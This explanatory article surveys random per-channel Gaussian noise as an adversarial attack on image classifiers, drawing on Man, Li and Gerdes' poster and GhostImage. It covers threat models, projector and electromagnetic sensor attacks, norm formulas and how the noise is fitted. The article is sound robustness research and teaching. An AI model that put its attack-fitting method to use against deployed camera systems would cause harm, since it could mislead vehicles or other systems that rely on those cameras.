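# Random per-channel noise as an adversarial perturbation of image classifiers

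## Image classifiers and attackers who cannot set single pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". Most are neural networks trained on labelled examples. An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture intended to make the classifier return a wrong label. Early research dealt with attackers who could edit the digital file and set every pixel as they liked. Random per-channel noise suits an attacker with much less control, for example one who shines light into a camera from a distance. This attacker disturbs the red, green and blue layers of the picture with random noise, and chooses only the noise's average level in each colour and how much it varies from pixel to pixel. Man, Li and Gerdes (2019) first described the attack in a short poster, *Perceived Adversarial Examples*.

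### Images, logits and decision boundaries

A classifier receives a colour image as an array of width × height × 3 numbers, one for each pixel in each of the red, green and blue colour channels. The running example is a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph measures 32 × 32 pixels, so it consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The dataset's files store each number as one byte, with the 1,024 red values first, then the green, then the blue (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). A byte runs from 0 to 255, and programs often rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

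We can treat the 3,072 numbers as coordinates, so that a picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Any change to the picture moves the point.

For each array x in that space, the classifier computes a list Z(x) of raw scores, called logits, one for each class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which preserves their order. The predicted class, C(x), is the one with the highest logit. If a photograph of a ship has a logit of 6.1 for "ship", 5.8 for "truck" and less for every other class, the prediction is "ship". A change to the pixels that lowers the "ship" logit by 0.2 and raises the "truck" logit by 0.2 is enough to change the prediction to "truck".

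The two logits are equal at some point on the way from one prediction to the other. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the set of all images where their logits are equal. The prediction changes only where the two tied logits are also the highest, so a tie between "frog" and "truck" doesn't affect the prediction for an image that scores highest as a ship. The boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, so it has 3,071 dimensions in the running example. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) points out that these surfaces describe a classifier completely but are hard to measure or draw because they have so many dimensions.

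A perturbation δ is an array of the same shape as the picture x. The attacker adds it to the picture, and the attack works if the result, x′ = x + δ, lies on the other side of a classification boundary. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reserves the term "adversarial perturbation" for the shortest δ that crosses the boundary, which meets it at a right angle. That δ is called the worst-case perturbation here, because much longer and less well-aimed ones can be adversarial too. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses "adversarial" more broadly, for any input an attacker has designed to make a model err, however large or obvious the change. Per-channel noise requires this broader sense because it can be strong enough to tint the whole picture.

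### What counts as success

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of getting a cat classified as a dog. In an untargeted attack, any label other than "cat" will do. With ten classes, the untargeted attacker has nine acceptable outcomes and the targeted attacker has one, so a targeted attack is at least as hard. Gilmer and colleagues treat a report that targeted attacks are easier as a sign that something went wrong in the evaluation, such as an attack algorithm that got stuck.

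The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal, which for a targeted attack with target t is C(x + δ) = t. For untargeted attacks, some researchers count errors and others count changed labels. The two counts can differ because a classifier with 80% accuracy misclassifies a fifth of its pictures even without an attack.

When the noise is random, the same picture with the same noise settings may fool the classifier on one draw but not on the next. A success rate of 60% could therefore mean that 60% of the pictures fool the classifier on every draw, or that every picture fools it on 60% of draws. An attacker who gets many tries at one camera would much prefer the second case.

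### How much of the picture an attacker controls

At one extreme, the attacker knows the exact picture and can set every value in it. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, and very small changes to them are enough to move the image across the nearest part of the classifier's decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reached every target they tried on a CIFAR classifier. In the version of their attack that limits the largest change to any single value, the largest change averaged 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three steps out of 255, and 0.019 for the hardest targets.

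An attacker who does not know the picture in advance can still prepare one fixed pattern and add it to any picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, built such patterns by going through a set of pictures one at a time. Whenever the current pattern did not change a picture's label, they computed the smallest addition that would, added it to the pattern, and shrank the result to fit a size limit. They used 10,000 pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested the patterns on 50,000 others. The patterns changed no value by more than 10, where the brightest value in a picture is typically around 250. They changed the labels of 78% to 94% of the new pictures, depending on the network. On the one network where they tried it, a pattern fitted to only 500 pictures, fewer than one per class, changed the labels of more than 30% of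 new pictures.

So the attack loses surprisingly little effectiveness when the attacker cannot see the picture. But each value of the fixed pattern has to reach the picture roughly as designed.

An attacker who can only choose a noise distribution cannot set single pixels. If the noise has a mean and a spread in each colour channel, the attacker chooses six numbers instead of 3,072. The value at each pixel is random, so each draw with the same six numbers gives a different δ. At best, the attacker can choose the six numbers so that a large share of the draws put the image on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Noise with parameters chosen this way is fitted noise. The attacker may fit it to one known picture (an image-specific fit), or to a set of pictures and then use it on others (a shared fit).

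### How pixel control gets lost

Attackers mostly lose control of single pixels because they work through a sensor. In *GhostImage* (2020), Man, Li and Gerdes aimed a projector at a camera so that light bouncing between the lens elements formed a patch, or "ghost", over the object in the picture. The recorded values varied with the path from projector to camera, and their measurements showed that pixel values in the ghost followed Gaussian distributions. In their formulation, the equipment and the surroundings set a lower limit on the spread of this noise. If that limit were zero, the attacker would again have full control of the pixels. The two kinds of attacker therefore differ in degree, and better equipment narrows the gap.

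The projected pattern gets coarser with distance. With a cheap zoom lens on the projector, Man and colleagues could fit a grid of 32 × 32 blocks into the ghost at one metre, but only 2 × 2 at five metres, which is close to a single flat colour.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, study attackers who beam radio waves at the cable between an image sensor and its processor. The cable picks up the waves like an antenna. The attacker can adjust the signal's frequency, power and duration, and the transmitting antenna's distance and angle, but cannot set individual pixels. The resulting pictures have noisy dots and coloured strips.

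Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) explain the strips in *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*. Each light-sensitive element sits behind a filter of one colour, with green and red alternating along one row and blue and green along the next. The sensor sends the picture row by row. When interference corrupts a row, the receiver drops it and moves the following row into its place. From there on, the software takes blue readings for green and green readings for red, until another lost row restores the order. More effective interference generally produced more strips, but their position depended on which rows it happened to corrupt.

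This is good evidence that remote attackers lose control of single pixels. It is weaker evidence that per-channel noise is a good model of the control they still have, because a strip affects a band of rows, while per-channel noise has the same distribution over the whole picture. Zhang and colleagues (2026) also assume a more capable radio attacker, who knows the data protocol in detail and can generate any waveform. This might allow finer control, although they transmitted a plain sine wave in their own experiments.

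Remote attackers usually also have no access to the image the camera captures. The attacker in *GhostImage* cannot access the camera's hardware, firmware or images, but Man and colleagues assume that someone with the same type of camera can obtain the undisturbed image of the object in advance. That assumption seems reasonable for a road sign but much less so for a passer-by.

### The threat model of the 2019 poster

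A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The one in *Perceived Adversarial Examples* is brief, and both the noise model and the fitting method depend on it.

The attacker knows the classifier's architecture and trained weights. Man and colleagues call this white-box access, and the term has that meaning throughout. In the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, and one who has the model and its weights but not the training data is grey-box. The poster's attacker is grey-box by that definition, since the only data available is the test dataset, the labelled pictures that developers set aside for checking a classifier. Both terms describe an attacker who knows a lot. According to NIST, the main reason for assuming this much knowledge is to test how a system holds up against the worst adversary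 it could face.

The attacker does not have the images that the classifier will receive later, and cannot manipulate pixels individually or deterministically. The attacker can only affect each colour channel independently, with random noise from distributions calculated on the test dataset. Man and colleagues attribute the randomness to variation in the signal source and in the path to the sensor. The goal is a targeted attack with a small perturbation δ, though they set no fixed limit on its size. The electromagnetic interference in their demonstration was light from a projector.

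Taken literally, this threat model requires noise distributions that are shared across pictures. In the poster's digital test, however, Man and colleagues computed separate distributions for each pair of picture and target class, and for the projector demonstration they again fitted the noise to the picture they were about to attack. The poster's success rates therefore apply to an attacker who knows the picture and is thus stronger than the one in the threat model.

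The poster is undated, but the programme of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (2019) lists it for the 40th symposium, in San Francisco on 20–22 May 2019. The National Science Foundation's record gives the same venue and year. Man and colleagues followed the poster with *GhostImage* at RAID 2020, a conference on attacks, intrusions and defences.

### Why the weaker attacker matters

Most research on robustness has assumed that the attacker can set individual pixels. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defences in 2018 and found well over fifty that used the same rules: the attacker receives a picture from the dataset and may add any perturbation up to a certain size. They thought these rules fitted real threats badly. For example, an attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) had already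 noted that all previous attacks on neural networks fed the altered input straight to the model. *SoK* (2024) describes a shift towards more realistic attackers since then. However, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) still describes modifying a model's input as hard in the real world, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) gives the need for precise control of the input as a reason why gradient-based attacks transfer poorly to physical objects.

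An attacker who can set every pixel can reproduce any draw of noise, so if no perturbation of a given size changes a label, no noise of that size will either. However, a classifier that fails under a precise change of three steps in 255 may well withstand far larger random changes, because noise rarely produces the right combination of 3,072 values. Guarantees against small perturbations are also of little use here, because the attacker's disturbance need not be small. People do not usually look at the frames a camera passes to a classifier, so Man and colleagues put no small cap on the size of the disturbance in *GhostImage*. They still tried to keep it small, because a stronger disturbance takes more power and is easier to notice.

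The argument about the stop sign also applies to noise, since an attacker could blind the camera with a bright enough light instead of fitting distributions to a classifier. Man and colleagues answer that blinding is easy to detect and that defences against it exist. Blinding also cannot make a camera system report one particular wrong sign. That is a fair case for the targeted attack, but blinding is simpler and remains hard to beat when any error will do.

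## Noise with one Gaussian per colour channel, and how its size is measured

A Gaussian (or normal) distribution has two parameters: a mean μ, around which its values cluster, and a standard deviation σ, which is their typical distance from the mean. In *Perceived Adversarial Examples*, Man, Li and Gerdes gave each colour channel a Gaussian of its own. At every pixel, the noise in channel c is a fresh random draw:

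δ_c ~ N(μ_c, σ_c²), for c = red, green and blue

The noise is drawn independently for each pixel and colour channel, so the attacker's six parameters are μ_R, μ_G, μ_B, σ_R, σ_G and σ_B.

In *GhostImage*, Man and colleagues started from an even simpler model, with a single Gaussian for all three channels. They assumed that the equipment fixed σ, so the attacker could adjust only how much to brighten the whole picture. They judged that too little control for a targeted attack, and moved to one Gaussian per channel because a projector can shine different amounts of red, green and blue.

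Their measurements of projected light support the Gaussian shape. The assumptions that pixels are independent and share one distribution are more doubtful. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, point out that the central limit theorem can justify a Gaussian shape for a sum of many small errors, but not these two assumptions. They photographed a still scene 30 times with a smartphone sensor. The standard deviation of the noise was about 0.014 where the average pixel value was 0.025, and about 0.054 where it was 0.7. Neighbouring sensor elements can also leak charge into each other, which makes their errors similar. These measurements are of the camera's own noise, but an attacker's light falls on the same sensor, so its grain probably also depends on how bright the picture is underneath.

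### Tint and grain

Each draw splits into two parts:

δ_c = μ_c + σ_c · z, where z is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1

The first part, the channel mean, is the same at every pixel. The second part, the grain, differs from pixel to pixel.

In a mid-grey area, all three channel values are 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With channel means of (0, 0.1, 0) and no grain, every pixel becomes (0.5, 0.6, 0.5), a pale green. Three equal means would only lighten or darken the area, so the differences between them produce the colour. If grain with σ = 0.1 is added in every channel, one pixel might become (0.43, 0.71, 0.52) and its neighbour (0.58, 0.55, 0.39). The speckles are coloured because the three channels vary independently.

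A tint doesn't change the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it preserves edges and textures. Grain does change them. With σ = 0.1, the difference between two neighbours in one channel changes by a root-mean-square amount of about 0.14. Grain hardly affects the average colour, because the random parts mostly cancel over 1,024 pixels. The average of a channel ends up within about 0.1/32 = 0.003 of its intended mean, which is less than one step out of 255. The attacker can therefore predict the tint almost perfectly, even though they can't predict any single pixel.

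Man and colleagues say their perturbed pictures look as though someone had applied a colour filter. This captures the overall impression but is not exact, because a real filter multiplies the light and leaves black unchanged, whereas a positive channel mean is added everywhere and so also shows in the shadows.

### Keeping the values in range

Adding noise can push a value outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Such values are usually clipped, so anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. At mid-grey, noise with σ = 0.1 almost never reaches these limits. At a black pixel, clipping sets every negative draw to 0, so the noise has a mean of 0.04 instead of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.058 instead of 0.1. At a white pixel, the mean is −0.04 and the standard deviation is again 0.058. Clipped noise therefore lightens blacks and darkens whites, which reduces the picture's contrast.

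Clipping also limits the tint. If the green value is already 1, noise with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1 leaves it unchanged in 84% of draws and lowers it in the rest, for an average change of −0.008. The green tint therefore appears in shadows and mid-tones but not in white areas. In photographs studied by Azzari and colleagues, clipping reduced the spread of the noise near white and made its distribution non-Gaussian.

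Clipping never increases the change that the noise makes to a value, so the sizes computed below from μ and σ are upper limits on the change in a clipped picture.

In the poster, Man and colleagues passed the sum of picture and noise through the tanh function, a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and 1. Neither this attack nor the other one used plain clipping. The poster's printed formula, tanh(x + δ + 1)/2, gives values from −0.5 to 0.5. Presumably they meant Carlini and Wagner's form, (tanh(x + δ) + 1)/2, which stays between 0 and 1 and requires the picture to be in matching transformed units. This form shrinks the noise. Its slope at an output value v is 2v(1 − v), so a channel mean of 0.1 raises a mid-grey value by about 0.05 and a value of 0.9 by only about 0.02. If that reading is right, the poster's μ and σ are not in pixel units, and the size of δ is not the size of the visible change.

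For one set of digital tests in *GhostImage*, Man and colleagues instead divided every value in the picture by the largest one. If the noise raises the largest value to 1.3, all the others are divided by 1.3 too. Their model of a real camera has a similar effect, because automatic exposure darkens the scene when extra light enters the lens. In their example, with 300 lux of room light and 400 lux from the projector, the object keeps 300/700 of its brightness, or about 43%. A measure of the added light alone leaves out this dimming, which changes the picture a great deal.

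### Norms, and the expected norm of a random perturbation

A norm condenses the 3,072 values of δ into one number. The usual family, as defined in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), is

‖δ‖_p = (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p)

The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ2 norm is their Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest change dominates, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. Raising every green value in a 32 × 32 picture by 0.1 gives an ℓ1 norm of 102.4, an ℓ2 norm of 3.2 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1. The largest possible ℓ2 norm of a change to such a picture is √3,072, or 55.43 (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018, *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*).

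When δ is random, its norm is random too. The natural summary is the expected norm, E‖δ‖_p, which we can estimate by drawing the noise many times and averaging the norms of the draws. If we averaged the draws before taking the norm, the random variation would cancel and only the mean colour shift would remain. For example, if a single value is 0.3 half of the time and −0.1 the other half, its absolute value averages 0.2, but averaging the signed values first gives only 0.1.

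The norm of the mean perturbation is a lower bound on the expected norm, ‖E δ‖_p ≤ E‖δ‖_p. This follows from Jensen's inequality, by which a convex function's value at an average is at most the average of its values. Norms are convex because the midpoint between two vectors is never longer than the average of their lengths.

### Two published formulas that leave out the grain

The poster and *GhostImage* each contain a formula for the expected norm. Man and colleagues gave this one in the poster, without defining n:

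E‖δ‖_p = n^(1/p) · (|μ_R| + |μ_G| + |μ_B|)

In *GhostImage*, Man and colleagues replaced it with the following, where n = 3wh is the number of values in the picture:

E‖δ‖_p = [(n/3) · (μ_R^p + μ_G^p + μ_B^p)]^(1/p)

Neither formula contains σ, so both give zero-mean noise a size of 0, however strong the grain is. With σ = 0.3 in every channel, the noise would make a picture hard to recognise and would have a typical length of 0.3 × 55.4 = 16.6.

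The *GhostImage* formula gives the norm of the mean perturbation. The vector E δ holds μ_R at each of the wh red positions, μ_G at each green one and μ_B at each blue one, and its ℓp norm is exactly the expression above. The formula lacks absolute value signs, so means of opposite sign would cancel for p = 1, but this doesn't matter in an attack with light, which can only be added. By Jensen's inequality, the formula gives a lower bound on the expected norm, which it is supposed to equal. For p = 2, it is exact only if there is no grain.

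A second problem with the poster's formula is that, if n = wh, it adds up the norms of the three channels' means. The norm of the whole is at most that sum, and usually smaller. For example, if μ = (0.1, 0.1, 0) and there is no grain, δ is a fixed array with 2,048 values of 0.1 and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(2,048 × 0.01) ≈ 4.5. The *GhostImage* formula also gives 4.5, but the poster's gives 32 × 0.2 = 6.4 if n = wh, or 11.1 if n = 3wh.

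With n = wh, the two formulas agree when only one channel has a nonzero mean or when p = 1. Otherwise, the poster's formula overstates the size of mixed tints. When p = 2, it does so by a factor of 1.4 for two equal channels and 1.7 for three. An attacker trying to keep the formula's result small therefore has a reason to tint only one channel. The noise in the poster's projector demonstration looked mostly green, but one example isn't enough to establish that the formula was the cause.

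### The exact expected norms

For p = 2 the exact result takes two lines. The variance of a random value is its mean square minus its squared mean, so the mean square of δ_c is μ_c² + σ_c². Adding this up over all pixels and channels gives

E‖δ‖₂² = wh · Σ_c (μ_c² + σ_c²)

The square root of this is the root-mean-square length. The derivation doesn't assume that the noise is independent or Gaussian, so the formula also holds for the correlated noise of real sensors, as long as the noise has the same mean and variance at every pixel within a channel.

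With μ = (0, 0.1, 0) and σ = 0.1 in every channel, the expected squared length is 1,024 × (0.01 + 0.03) = 40.96, so the root-mean-square length is 6.4. The norm of the mean is √(1,024 × 0.01) = 3.2, half the root-mean-square length. Three quarters of the expected squared length comes from random variation around the mean. E‖δ‖₂ is only about 0.0005 below the root-mean-square length. The length of a single draw varies by only about 0.08 around 6.4, and this consistency also helps explain why classifiers withstand zero-mean noise.

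For p = 1 we need the average absolute value of a Gaussian. The distribution of that absolute value is the folded normal, because the negative half folds over onto the positive half. Tsagris, Beneki and Hassani (2014), in *On the Folded Normal Distribution*, give its mean as

m(μ, σ) = σ · √(2/π) · exp(−μ²/(2σ²)) + μ · [1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below x. The expected ℓ1 norm is then wh times the sum of m over the three channels. In the example, m is 0.080 in the red and blue channels, which have only grain, and 0.117 in the green. The total is 283, against 102.4 for the norm of the mean.

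There is no such simple formula for p = ∞, because the largest of several thousand draws depends on the far tail of the distribution. For zero-mean grain with the same σ in N values, the expected maximum is at most σ · √(2 ln(2N)), a bound that grows very slowly with the size of the picture. The expected maximum itself is about 3.7σ for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and about 4.7σ for the 268,203 values of a 299 × 299 picture, while the ℓ2 norm of the same grain is more than nine times larger for the second picture than for the first. In the example, the largest change is most likely to be in the green channel, because the tint shifts every draw there away from zero.

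| Norm | Norm of the mean | Expected norm, with grain |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 102.4 | 283 |
| ℓ2 | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | about 0.43 |

*Sizes for a 32 × 32 picture with μ = (0, 0.1, 0) and σ = 0.1 in every channel, before clipping.*

### Why σ became a separate term

Both attacks fit the noise by minimising an objective, the sum of the noise's size and a measure of how far the attack is from success. If the size formula contained only the means, grain would not increase the objective, and the fit could use any amount of it. Man and colleagues therefore added σ to the poster's objective. They say the size term keeps the noise small on average and the σ term keeps it small at its peak.

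This is partly reasonable, because the peak of the grain is a fixed multiple of σ for a picture of fixed size. But the two terms are on very different scales. In the example above, raising σ from 0 to 0.1 in all three channels doubles the root-mean-square length from 3.2 to 6.4, while the separate term rises by at most 0.3, if σ stands for the sum of the three standard deviations. The poster's objective therefore gives grain less than a tenth of the weight it would have if measured by length. The exact formula would have made a second term unnecessary.

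The first objective in *GhostImage* has the same structure, but σ stands for peak energy consumption. Man and colleagues then fixed σ at the lowest value the attacker's equipment can reach and dropped the term. The omission then matters much less, because with σ fixed, the exact squared length is the squared norm of the mean plus a constant. Of two tints, the one with the smaller norm of the mean therefore also has the smaller true length. The only remaining error is a slight one in the balance between size and success.

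They later replaced the norm with a penalty that rises faster for negative values than for positive ones, because a projector cannot remove light. The penalty is a sum of two exponentials, with rates of 8 and 2, and they again computed its expectation by inserting the means. For Gaussian noise, the exact expectation of an exponential with rate α is larger than this by a factor of exp(α²σ²/2). With σ = 0.1, that factor is 1.38 for the rate of 8 and 1.02 for the rate of 2, so the true penalty on negative values is heavier than the one they computed.

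The published formulas are right if we assume that the noise only adds light. Its ℓ1 norm is then the sum of its values, and the expected sum is wh · (μ_R + μ_G + μ_B) whatever σ is. Gaussian noise can go negative, but the error is less than 0.1% when each channel's mean is at least three times its σ. Man and colleagues say that size in *GhostImage* represents the power and cost of the attack, and for that purpose a total that ignores variation between pixels is reasonable.

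Pixel values are not proportional to light intensity. *What Color Is the Text?* (2025) gives the conversion for the common sRGB encoding, in which a value of 0.5 stands for about 21% of full intensity. Raising a pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 takes about ten times as much light as raising one from 0 to 0.1, but the two changes have the same size under a norm.

### Why a norm is a poor guide to how visible a tint is

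Researchers more often use norms as a proxy for visibility. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in attacks. Half of the 27 did so because earlier papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

The norm of a perturbation matches human perception poorly in both directions. Sharif and colleagues cite small rotations and shifts of CIFAR-10 pictures that look nearly the same as the originals but have ℓ2 distances from them of at least 15.83. In their own user study, changing about 4% of the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, an amount comparable to earlier attacks, could reduce people's accuracy to 3%.

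A norm does not depend on where the changes are, which is a weakness when measuring noise made of tint and grain. Shuffling the changes among the pixels can turn a smooth shift into speckle, but it leaves every ℓp norm the same. To test how much this matters, Sen and colleagues showed people a photograph and let them strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice the change. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. On a photograph of a macaw, people noticed a standard adversarial pattern at a median ℓ2 norm of about 1,049, with pixel values running to 255. For a shift of equal size at every pixel, the median was about 4,402. These norms correspond to an average change of about 2 steps per value for the pattern and 8.5 for the shift.

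The shift in that experiment raised dark values and lowered bright ones, so it reduced contrast and was not quite a tint. But it was the closest of their ten perturbations to a channel mean, and the result fits what Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) argue in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, that changing all pixels of one colour in the same way is less noticeable than changing pixels separately because it preserves shading and the outlines of objects. A tint without grain is a simple case of this, since it applies the same rule to every pixel.

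A tint that covers only part of the frame may be easier to spot. In a study by Sen and colleagues, people noticed a shift in a central square of a panda photograph at a median of 6 steps, and a shift of the whole picture at 9.5. The square changed only about a ninth as many pixels, but Sen and colleagues suspect that its edge made it easier to notice. Ghosts formed by light in a camera lens also have edges.

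The other weakness concerns colour. Equal steps in red, green and blue values are not equal steps for the eye. Colour scientists deal with this by converting colours to coordinates for lightness, colourfulness (chroma) and hue, and computing a distance there. The current standard formula of the International Commission on Illumination is CIEDE2000:

ΔE = √[(ΔL′/(k_L·S_L))² + (ΔC′/(k_C·S_C))² + (ΔH′/(k_H·S_H))² + ΔR]

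Here ΔL′, ΔC′ and ΔH′ are the differences in lightness, chroma and hue. The S factors and the interaction term ΔR are corrections based on large studies of human colour judgements, and the k factors are normally 1. The table below applies the formula to a mid-grey area with four different tints.

| Channel means | Effect on mid-grey | ℓ2 norm (32 × 32) | CIEDE2000 difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0, 0) | reddish | 3.2 | 11 |
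| (0, 0.1, 0) | greenish | 3.2 | 17 |
| (0, 0, 0.1) | bluish | 3.2 | 12 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | lighter grey | 5.5 | 9 |

The first three tints have the same norm, but the green one is clearly the most visible as measured by CIEDE2000. The grey shift has the largest norm of the four and the smallest colour difference. CIEDE2000 was designed for smaller differences than these, so the order of the four values is more reliable than their ratios.

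The starting colour also matters. *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2019) shows two copies of a saturated green patch with the same random noise, up to 15 steps out of 255 in either direction, added to the green channel of one and the blue channel of the other. The noise is visible only in the green channel. The paper also changes Carlini and Wagner's attack to minimise the accumulated CIEDE2000 colour difference instead of the ℓ2 norm. With the same search budget on 1,000 photographs, the average ℓ2 norm rose from 0.92 to 1.22 while the accumulated colour difference fell from 114 to 68. Because the attack minimises that same colour difference, the fall is weaker evidence about human viewers than a user study would be.

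CIEDE2000 is still widely used, according to *Perceptual Color Difference Modeling Using Machine Learning and Human Similarity Judgments* (2026), which also cites work showing that it and two older formulas differ substantially, particularly for highly saturated colours. A strong tint in one channel can produce such colours. CIEDE2000 also compares one pixel at a time. To measure a whole picture, Zhao and colleagues and *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) both combine the per-pixel differences with an ℓ2 norm, which again does not depend on where the changes are. A perceptual colour distance therefore improves the comparison between a green tint and a blue one, but not the comparison between tint and grain.

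Recent work tends to report norm and visibility separately. *RAID* (2025), a collection of attacked pictures, adds two measures of image similarity to its ℓ∞ limits, because the limit alone does not show how distorted a picture is. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) does the same for ℓ1 attacks, and treats a lower score as less measured distortion, not as proof that people would miss the change. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) includes a small study in which ten participants looked at pictures from four attacks, all with the same ℓ∞ limit of 16 steps, and picked the half that seemed most disturbed. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack and about 30% of those from two others.

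All of these measures compare a disturbed picture with its original, and participants in the study by Sen and colleagues could look back at the original at any time. Someone viewing a frame from a camera under attack has no original to compare it with. They could mistake a mild tint for evening light or a badly set white balance, but coloured speckle in a well-lit scene is harder to attribute to an ordinary cause.

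## Fitting the noise parameters to a classifier and to test images

To fit the noise, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the six parameters to make the objective as low as possible. In the 2019 poster, Man and colleagues used this one:

E‖δ‖_p + σ + c · (max_{i≠t} E[Z_i(x′)] − E[Z_t(x′)])

The first term is the expected norm of the noise, and the second is the separate penalty on grain. The bracket contains the gap between the target class's expected logit and the highest expected logit among the other classes. The constant c sets how heavily this gap is weighted relative to the size of the noise.

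Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a ship classified as "frog". With the current noise settings, the average logits are 5.0 for "ship", 4.6 for "truck", 3.8 for "frog" and lower for every other class. The strongest rival is "ship", so the gap between the strongest rival and "frog" is 5.0 − 3.8 = 1.2. When this gap falls below zero, "frog" has the highest average logit.

### Why the objective contains a logit gap

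The attack succeeds if the predicted class is t. A small change in the noise usually doesn't change whether this condition is met, so the condition gives an optimiser no direction to move in. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner) replaces it with a smoother function that is zero or negative exactly when the attack succeeds. The paper compares seven such functions, and the best produced perturbations about a third as large as the worst. The logit gap was among the best. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss and the most common choice in earlier attacks, was the worst.

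Their explanation is that the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version, while its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat around the original picture and steep near the boundary. A value of c large enough to get the search moving on the flat part is far too large on the steep part, where the search then reaches the target class without keeping the perturbation small.

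Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c for which the attack succeeds, and they searched for it separately in each case. On handwritten digits, their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger than necessary.

Man and colleagues used c = 100 throughout the poster's digital test. A green tint of 0.1 adds 3.2 to the ℓ2 norm, but with this c, an improvement of only 0.032 in the gap is enough to offset that increase. The size terms therefore can't have influenced the result much.

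The poster also sets no floor on the gap, so a wider lead for the target always lowers the objective further, whereas Carlini and Wagner stop counting the gap once the attack has succeeded. The poster's fit therefore tends to make the noise stronger than it needs to be. The extra strength is less wasteful for random noise than for a fixed perturbation, because noise that only just succeeds on average will fail on many draws.

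### Estimating the expected logits

The expected logit of a class is its average over all possible draws of the noise. If the classifier were linear, this would equal the logit of the picture with only the tint added, since positive and negative grain would cancel. A deep network has many nonlinear layers, so the cancellation is incomplete, and Man and colleagues considered an exact expression for the expected logit too hard to obtain.

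They instead used the Monte Carlo method, drawing the noise r times (100 on the poster), running the classifier on each perturbed picture, and averaging the results. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, explain why such an average is trustworthy. It is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and it converges to the true value as r grows. Its typical error is proportional to 1/√r. If the "frog" logit has a standard deviation of 0.5 from draw to draw, the average of 100 draws has a standard deviation of 0.05, and halving that would take 400 draws.

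The estimate printed in the poster is

Σ_{j=1…r} [max_{i≠t} Z_i(x′_j) − Z_t(x′_j)]

where x′_j is the picture with the jth draw of noise. This doesn't match the objective, for two reasons.

First, the formula is missing the factor 1/r, so it gives a sum instead of an average, which is 100 times too large when r = 100. If the program also omitted the factor, the real weight on success was 10,000 and would have changed with the number of draws. *GhostImage*, by Man and colleagues, does divide by the number of draws.

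Second, the order of two operations is reversed. The objective averages each logit over the draws and then picks the strongest rival, but the estimate picks the strongest rival in each draw and then averages. Two draws are enough to show the difference:

| | Ship | Truck | Frog (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second draw | 3 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 4.5 |

By the objective's definition, the gap is 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, which looks like success even though "frog" loses on both draws. The printed estimate, after division by r, gives 5 − 4.5 = +0.5. The estimate is the stricter of the two because, again by Jensen's inequality, an average of maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. It is also closer to what the attacker wants. The two versions agree when the same rival leads on every draw.

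Even the stricter version can mislead. If "frog" is behind by 1 on nine draws and ahead by 10 on the tenth, the average gap is −0.1, although nine of the ten draws fail. In *GhostImage*, Man and colleagues consistently take the maximum of the averages, in both the definition and the estimate, but a fit based on that maximum could produce noise like that in the table.

### How a gradient reaches μ and σ

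The optimiser needs the slope of the objective with respect to each parameter. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing slopes in a neural network, gives the slope of the gap with respect to each value in the image. The step from those values to μ and σ is less obvious, because we can't differentiate the drawing of a random number.

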